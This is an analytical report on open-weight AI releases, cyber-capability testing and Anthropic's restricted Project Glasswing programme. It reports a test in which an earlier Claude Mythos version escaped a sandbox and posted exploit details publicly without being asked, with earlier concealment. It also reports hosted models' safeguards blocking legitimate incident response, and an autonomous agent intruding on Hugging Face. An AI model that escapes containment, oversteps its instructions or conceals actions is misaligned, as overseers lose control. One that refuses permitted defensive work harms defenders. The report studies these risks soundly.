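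K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. K3 may therefore be more useful to a malicious person than its lower scores suggest. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in. Their simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected companies.

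*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of the model of that name, promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot said it was preparing the technical details with the companies that would run the model. Whatever the reason for the delay, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

### What people gain from open weights

Open models are often cheaper to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open models with versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus that had similar results on short hacking tasks. Each long run was an attempt at the simulated network attack and used 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

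| Open model | Closed model | Cost of a long run, open and closed | Cost per task both always solved, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

Actual costs may differ from AISI's figures, which use the developers' advertised prices even though AISI ran the open models through other companies. DeepSeek's very cheap long run achieved less than the Opus run. Low prices help attackers as well as defenders, and the figures leave out staff, hardware and the work of repairing any flaws the models find.

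Someone who runs their own copy of a model can keep their data in-house, and no provider can change or retire that copy. For example, a hospital that cannot use hosted models could run gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that this model did nearly as well as o3 on HealthBench, a test made of realistic health conversations. The test doesn't measure whether patients get better care, and OpenAI warns against using the model for diagnosis or treatment.

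Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to a model's weights. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look acceptable, so that outside researchers could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

Evidence for wider economic benefits is harder to find. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open models themselves and relied partly on research into open-source software. One 2024 study projected that such software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Most open-source software runs on an ordinary computer, but large models need more powerful hardware, so their benefits may not spread as widely.

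### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some internal systems at Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained the attacker's real commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. With its help they reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This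 took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and credentials never left the company.

In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, went further, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway. Hugging Face said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack.

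Hugging Face's conclusion fits the evidence better than Sacks's. The safeguards were too broad because they blocked defensive work, but providers could fix that by approving incident responders in advance, without removing the safeguards for everyone. Even then, a self-hosted model would have had the advantage of keeping the credentials inside the company.

The incident is only one case, and Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, did not name the providers that refused. Commey points out that matched trials would be needed to measure how often hosted models block such work or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. It is also unclear whether the defenders needed a model only about a month old. If an older open model could have analysed the log, publishing GLM-5.2 helped their defence less than it appears to have. People who judge a release by its marginal risk should judge its benefits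 in the same way.

### How far behind are open models?

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by matching an open model with a closed model that did about as well and comparing their release dates. The short tasks in its July 2026 analysis covered skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, and each model had five attempts at each task.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
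|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between the best closed models and open models released from January to September 2025. It treats this gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data and gives a gap of four to eight months for general AI performance.

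The narrowing is less certain than the figures suggest. AISI has not published the 2025 results for individual models, and it considers the network attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few of them. It did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. The comparison also ends with closed models from February 2026, before two others, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match those advances.

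An attacker's wait can also be shorter or longer than the gap between release dates, because the attacker may steal a closed model before an open one is released, or may need months to put the open one to use.

### Can small increments add up?

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by its low marginal risk, since people could already download models that were nearly as capable.

Every release changes the baseline for judging the next one. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them partway through the testing. It concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The same model would have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier. Özcan and colleagues therefore call OpenAI's standard a moving target.

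If each new model is 5% more capable than the best one already available, fifteen releases will roughly double the capability of the models people can download, although each developer can truthfully say that it added little. OpenAI overlooked a smaller version of this problem when it compared the last GPT-2 model only with the one before it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the danger and say developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of small advances adds up to a dangerous level.

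Harm can also rise faster than ability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated one, and a model must succeed at all of them. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete the attack about 3% of the time, compared with 19% for a model at 95% per step and about 52% for one at 98%.

Open models improved quickly on the real test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, reached step 11 on average, and K3 reached step 17 the following month. Three days after K3's launch, the Chinese company Alibaba introduced an early version of another very large model and promised to publish its weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

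An absolute limit would prevent this gradual accumulation. But if one company has already published a model above the limit, the main effect of stopping a second company from publishing an equivalent one is to lose its benefits. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a single developer that cannot influence the others, but a poor one for a government that can restrict many developers at once, because the government's decision also affects the next baseline.

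### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer tries to act responsibly, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

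Suppose that ten developers each have a similar model that nobody should release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. With 20 developers, it is 88%. To keep the total risk at 10%, each of the ten would need an error rate of about 1%. The risk is lower if developers tend to make the same mistakes, because their errors then coincide more often. If all ten always made the same decision, the risk would be 10%.

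Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence and, if they still disagree, become less willing to act alone, for example by following a majority vote. If six of the ten developers had to approve a release and their errors were independent, they would wrongly approve one only about 0.015% of the time.

The curse also works in the other direction, because giving many parties a veto can lead to too much restriction. If a release needs the approval of all ten, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good model, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

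Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's theory fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that everyone wants the same good outcome and is judging the same action, whereas AI companies compete and have different models. A company may publish weights to attract customers even if it agrees with its rivals about the danger, and more discussion would not remove that motive. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, whose open R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks. But general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps people make weapons, so the contrast doesn't prove that DeepSeek made a mistake.

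### Opening models in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, would leave most models open to everyone. Above a certain level of risk, developers would offer downloads only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Developers could also provide a "sandbox", a controlled environment where researchers work with a model without receiving its weights.

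Vetted downloads are weak protection for the most dangerous models, because a single leak turns a restricted release into an open one. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a file, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Licences do not solve this problem. Meta's terms for its later models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used the models for Chinese military purposes.

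A sandbox is safer than releasing the weights because the developer can end access. It suits researchers who need to look inside a model, but not a hospital that must keep its records on its own computers or a company in Hugging Face's position. Smaller open models may meet some of those needs at much lower risk.

Someone also has to set the thresholds for the tiers. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own framework without outside oversight, and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. They want shared standards, some of which could become law. A national law would not bind developers abroad, but it could still reduce the number of developers able to release a dangerous model by mistake. In the earlier example, reliably preventing five of the ten developers from releasing the model would lower the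 chance of a wrong release from 65% to 41%.

A less restrictive measure would be to require a period of hosted access before a developer releases any powerful model's weights. People who need their own copy would wait a few weeks, while everyone else could use the model immediately. Hosted access alone would not show testers what an attacker could do by retraining the model, so the developer could state publicly which results would stop it from publishing the weights, then use the time to repeat OpenAI's adversarial training with outside testers.

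## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The company gave about 50 organisations hosted access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. This created a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before the public, and so before most attackers. Such a window helps only if defenders finish repairs before it closes. Seven months later, open-source projects had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

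### Why Anthropic withheld the model

The main reason for restricting access was the model's skill at hacking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. They found that, with little human help, it could discover zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in major operating systems and browsers, and often write working exploits for them. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

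Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic could also reverse its decision to withhold the model without consulting anyone.

In one test, Anthropic gave its models crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn the crashes into a way to run their own code. Mythos Preview did this reliably, using four different bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, could use only one, and unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally limits what a successful attacker can reach, so the results were not complete attacks on Firefox.

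*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack. The institute later tested Kimi K3 on the same attack.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
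| Firefox bugs used to run code | 1 | 4 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it a way in, the same conclusion it later reached about K3. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the network attack in six of ten.

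A general release would have added less risk than the list of discoveries suggests, because the public already had a model that was good at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code. Mythos Preview's main advances were in exploiting flaws and linking many steps into one attack. Attackers need those skills more than defenders do, though defenders can use them to prove that a flaw matters.

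### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

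Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse, such as building a computer worm. It did not block the requests, because defenders often have to write an exploit to show that a flaw is real. For public models with strong hacking skills, it planned to block worms and most exploit writing. It promised to report on the project within 90 days and did so after 45.

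Starting with the makers of widely used software makes sense, because one repair to Windows or Linux can protect everyone who installs it. But all eleven named partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most are very large companies. Hospitals, water utilities and small businesses had to wait for patches. Independent researchers and smaller security firms mostly had to use weaker models. The people who maintain open-source programs, often volunteers, could apply for access through a separate scheme.

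Patches also do not fix weaknesses in how organisations run their software. The simulated networks in the system card's external tests contained outdated programs, configuration errors and reused passwords. Early access to the model does not let a vendor such as Microsoft correct a hospital's reused password.

Choosing trustworthy users also doesn't remove the risk that the model itself will cause trouble. In a test of an earlier version, a simulated user told the model to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic says it saw no clear cases of concealment in the final version, as it sometimes had in earlier ones, but it still considered the risk of the model causing trouble itself to be higher than for any of its previous models.

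### From a candidate flaw to a protected user

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The results are public, so readers can see where the work slowed down.

The search produces candidates, which are only the model's guesses that something is wrong. A 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports 23,019 candidates, including 6,202 that the model rated high or critical in severity.

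People then have to check the candidates, a step called triage. Anthropic hired six security firms to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it was and write a report. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the candidates that the model had rated as serious. Of these, 1,587 were real flaws, but only 1,094 were of high or critical severity, so the model often overstated how serious a flaw was.

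The next step is to tell the maintainers privately. Under Anthropic's policy, details normally become public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers finish one sooner. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and had another 827 confirmed ones still to report. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

Several maintainers said they were severely short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Fixing a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average.

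Finally, users have to install the patch. Anthropic has no count of how many do, but it warns on the dashboard where it publishes its totals that a released patch may not be widely installed (Anthropic, 2026). For example, the WannaCry ransomware spread 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

The dashboard's totals cover flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) preserved the May figures in a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public.

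| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

Between those dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remained unpatched in November, even if no more were reported. Some of those will never need a patch because they are harmless in practice or not flaws at all.

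In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the 90-day period, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. The first explanation is now much weaker, because even if every fix counted by November was for a flaw reported before 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws, though Anthropic has since removed some reports from its totals as duplicates or mistakes.

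Organisations that own the code fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, so these fixes probably reached users quickly. Having people ready to make repairs mattered more than having the strongest model. The May update also reports that companies had used Claude Security, a scanning tool, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, when it was running on Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale.

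### How many flaws did Glasswing fix?

By November critics were calling the project a failure. The harshest account is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity. VulnCheck sells software vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but most of its figures come from Anthropic's own public ledger of individual findings.

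Garrity set 37,966 findings against just 217 marked as fixed, and noted that the second figure had risen by only 15 since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the full breakdown of the ledger:

| Status in the ledger, 2 November | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
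| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The top two rows add up to 5,083, close to the 5,087 flaws that the dashboard counts as reported, so the two sources nearly match on reports but differ on fixes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's 629 patched flaws include the 217 labelled "fixed". The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The ledger's label may lag because Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only when its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck's own records suggest that 217 is too low, since it had found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic.

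Maintainers fixed 629 of the 5,087 issues reported to them, or 12%, which is a poor rate for a project meant to give defenders a head start. This is a better measure than the 0.6% obtained by dividing 217 by 37,966, because the larger number includes tens of thousands of candidates that nobody had reported to maintainers and that they could hardly have fixed.

The jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, mostly shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, and it lists flaws that somebody else already knew about as "withdrawn". VulnCheck also read the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but it is no evidence about how often outsiders rediscover them.

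Garrity's doubts about accuracy have more substance. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are real, but this covers only the 6,376 that outside firms had reviewed, about a sixth of all candidates. It also counts bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Unreviewed reports can be much less accurate. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data for a huge number of other programs, had published 34 reports from Anthropic. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had nine still to assess. Other projects may reject fewer reports because curl is unusually well tested, but maintainers still have to spend time disproving false ones.

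Only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck tracked had been used in real attacks, which Garrity took as evidence that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be low if the project were working, since it aimed to fix flaws before attackers used them. The count also does not cover flaws that are still secret.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details, and that the project was "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. It also publishes a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it did not alter the details. The hash does not let them judge now how serious a flaw is, so they have to trust the company about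 that.

Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The British tests mainly measured attacks, so they don't settle this. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence against him, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. His claim is weaker if he means hacking in general, because Mythos clearly outperformed Opus 4.6 in both the Firefox and network tests.

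The strongest reply to the critics is that the dashboard leaves out most of the project. Cornelißen notes that it omits repairs Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own software. In May Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October they had found 129,000 verified flaws, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning, according to *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026). If partners fixed even a tenth of those 129,000, they made about twenty times as many repairs as the dashboard records. But the public evidence is detailed only for the slowest part of the project. There is very little about the partners' larger share, and outsiders cannot check their total. claudenews also warns that verified flaws are not necessarily fixed.

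### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations | Mythos models |
| By late August | Customers of some security companies and of Claude Security | Results from Mythos 5, without direct access |
| 6 October | Security teams and individuals who pass Anthropic's checks | Mythos 5.1 and other models, with fewer blocks |
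| 8 October | Established open-source projects | Free reports from Anthropic's strongest models |

In August, Anthropic restricted what people could do with the model instead of who could use it. It argued that a model is most dangerous when someone can ask it anything, and much less so when they receive only a finished product such as a patch or an alert. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes how security companies built Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into tools used by hospitals, utilities and banks. The tools run the model in the background and return results such as a list of suggested patches. They reached some of the organisations that the April programme had left out, without giving them a general hacking assistant.

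In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had been relaxing the safeguards on weaker models for approved security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malware, and is the only one open to individuals. Organisations that test security by attacking systems with the owner's permission need Red Team Access. Glasswing members moved to the highest level, Specialized Access. Until then, only some approved US organisations had been able to use Mythos 5.1, according to a Korean developers' forum post, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

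Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A company investigating a break-in may not want its records on another firm's servers, which was one reason Hugging Face ran an open model itself in July. Even if such a company is offered access, these terms would keep it from getting some of the model's benefits.

Two days later Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that choose to join. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company could not find enough people to check its findings, and by then had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. OSS Scanner skips the human check and sends the model's reports straight to maintainers.

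Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the OpenSSL encryption library, called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially valued reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer could confirm them at once. Unchecked reports have no fixed publication deadline, and projects can pause them.

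OSS Scanner removes the delay in checking by giving that work to maintainers, which suits OpenSSL because it has the staff. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports, so it offers little to the projects that asked Anthropic to slow down, which need people to write and test patches.

Meanwhile, the model Anthropic had withheld was becoming less exceptional. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed the British network attack in its best attempts, according to The Decoder. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dual-use security work blocked, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted and became the subject of a US government directive in June. On 27 July, 111 days after the launch of Glasswing, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which averaged 17 steps in the same attack,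 close to the average for Opus 4.6. Attackers could therefore download a model similar to Anthropic's previous public model, but still none equal to Mythos Preview.

### Did the head start become protection?

Mozilla almost certainly benefited from early access. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox that attackers with a similar model might have found, and it could deliver the fixes automatically. Other large software makers probably benefited too. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to the May update. Neither figure measures how many customers installed the patches.

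Open-source software got little protection. If an attacker had obtained an equivalent model in November and found the same 5,087 flaws, only about one in eight would have had a fix. Those flaws existed before Anthropic looked for them, so reporting them did not make the software worse. But attackers can use a public patch to find the flaw it fixes, as they could have done with EternalBlue, and AI models now make that quicker. Users who delay an update may be in more danger after the patch is released than before. Releasing many patches at once makes such delays more likely.

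Anthropic's partners had uncovered many flaws by October, but when the company announced a wider defence programme that month, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic still had good reason not to release Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Maintainers would have had the same backlog, and attackers would have had a better tool for exploiting it. But the restriction was too broad in one respect, because it excluded organisations that could have repaired their own systems, such as banks and utilities with capable security teams. Admitting more of them would have produced repairs as well as reports, while admitting more people who search other people's code would mainly have added to the backlog. If Anthropic had chosen partners by how quickly they could fix what they found, it might have got more protection with the same number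 of users and the same risk of misuse.

### Who gained commercially?

The launch partners got a valuable tool months before most of their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they could learn what the model did well while rival firms waited. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a further advantage because participants could buy access through their cloud services once the free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

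Anthropic gained publicity, close relations with some of the world's largest software buyers, and a reason for businesses to pay for Claude Security, which it offered to its Enterprise customers. But it could not sell its best model to the general public, and a company interested only in short-term revenue might well have released it. The gains give Anthropic a reason to prefer restrictions that it runs itself and can charge for, but they do not show that its warning was insincere, just as the publicity around GPT-2 did not show that OpenAI's was.

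About 3% of Anthropic's support was cash. The original support was $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, and in August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value as long as it sells the model at a profit, and they bring in new users. They can help maintainers find flaws and write patches, but they do not pay volunteers to check whether a patch breaks anything, which was the work in shortest supply.

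In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this one. In October, security teams that wanted the strongest models still had to apply to Anthropic.

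## How long should defenders have a head start? Three models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing without setting an end date for the defenders' head start. People who report software flaws usually set a deadline, after which they publish the details even if no patch is ready. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install a patch. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, allows 120 days.

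Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed how long a vulnerability should be kept secret. In their model, a public body sets the disclosure deadline and the software maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker usually takes longer than is best for society, so the public body shortens the deadline to speed up the patch.

For example, suppose a maker needs at least 45 days to patch a flaw but would take a year without pressure. The flaw does 1 unit of harm a day while it is secret, because a few attackers may have found it, and 10 units a day once the details are public, until the patch is ready.

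| Deadline | Patch ready | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Day 45 | 450 |
| 30 days | Day 45 | 180 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | 45 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 90 |
| None | Day 365 | 365 |

Arora and his co-authors also found that more time does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the public body can set a shorter deadline, although those users can leave everyone else worse off.

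Disclosure also shows attackers where to look. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) concluded that disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply, since they would find many of those flaws anyway. As AI makes such searches cheap, secrecy gives defenders less time, and their head start has to come from having a better AI model than attackers have.

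### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat the release of an AI model as a game with three players. The lab moves first and can release the model to everyone, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or keep it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks, and each can take one action a week.

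The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch over about nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days. The attacker has to either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. With a working exploit, the attacker can strike every week, doing 1 unit of damage if no users have installed the patch and less as more of them do. Shipping always succeeds, but each earlier step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the player's AI model.

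Nobody has measured those weekly chances, so Landolt and colleagues had a panel of five personas, all played by GPT-5.1, estimate them from published test results. The personas included a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The estimated weekly chance of writing a working exploit was 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Claude Mythos Preview. For writing a patch, the estimates were 24% and 31%.

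A step with a weekly chance p of success takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps gives these averages for a single flaw when both sides have the same AI model and the attacker finds the flaw independently:

| AI model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
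| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Both sides get faster, but the attacker gains more. When both sides have equal access in the full game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. A welfare of −13 is roughly the damage from 13 weeks of attacks on completely unpatched users.

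Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of tasks, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If every weekly chance had risen in the same proportion, the attacker would not have overtaken the defender in the table. The panel thought AI had become 6.5 times better at writing exploits since GPT-4o, but only about 3.4 times better at writing patches. A panel that judged those gains differently could have produced a different result.

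Giving the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6 lets the defender, rather than the attacker, finish first on average. The defender ships a patch after an average of 10.2 weeks, and the attacker needs 11.7 weeks to write an exploit. With two flaws and an assumed loss of 0.05 units for each week of delay, the best head start for the lab to give is 24 weeks. A head start of that length beginning at Glasswing's launch would have ended on 22 September 2026. Compared with immediate public release, it lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, about 93% of what the defender would gain if the attacker stayed a generation behind for the whole game.

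The figure of 168 days is much less certain than it looks. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 84 days, and real software has thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues also chose a delay cost from the range in which an intermediate window is best. If that cost is high enough, immediate release is best.

Landolt and colleagues tested the panel's estimates by varying them at random, 150 times for each of four model upgrades. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the trials. But they based the size of the variation on disagreement among five personas of the same model, which may well share the same mistakes. They present the result as support for early access, not as a precise estimate of how long it should last.

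The game is more useful for showing what limits the defender. The chances of writing and testing a patch affected the success of attacks more than any of the attacker's abilities did. When users install patches slowly, attackers get up to 54% of their exploits in the two-flaw game by working backwards from patches, but they stop doing this if everyone installs within about two weeks.

### Who has to wait under a restriction?

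The attacker in this game cannot get the new AI model until the lab releases it. Commey drops that assumption. A government's hackers might steal the weights, train their own model on the outputs of a hosted one, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains open-source software usually has fewer options. Restricting the model can therefore delay defenders more than attackers.

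Commey uses a substitution rate to measure how quickly a group finds another route to a comparable capability. A group with a rate of s per year waits 1/s years on average, and the chance that it finds a substitute within t years is 1 − exp(−st). The rates for independent routes add, so each extra route shortens the average wait.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes at an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would therefore have given the capability to the 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders who would still lack it after that year.

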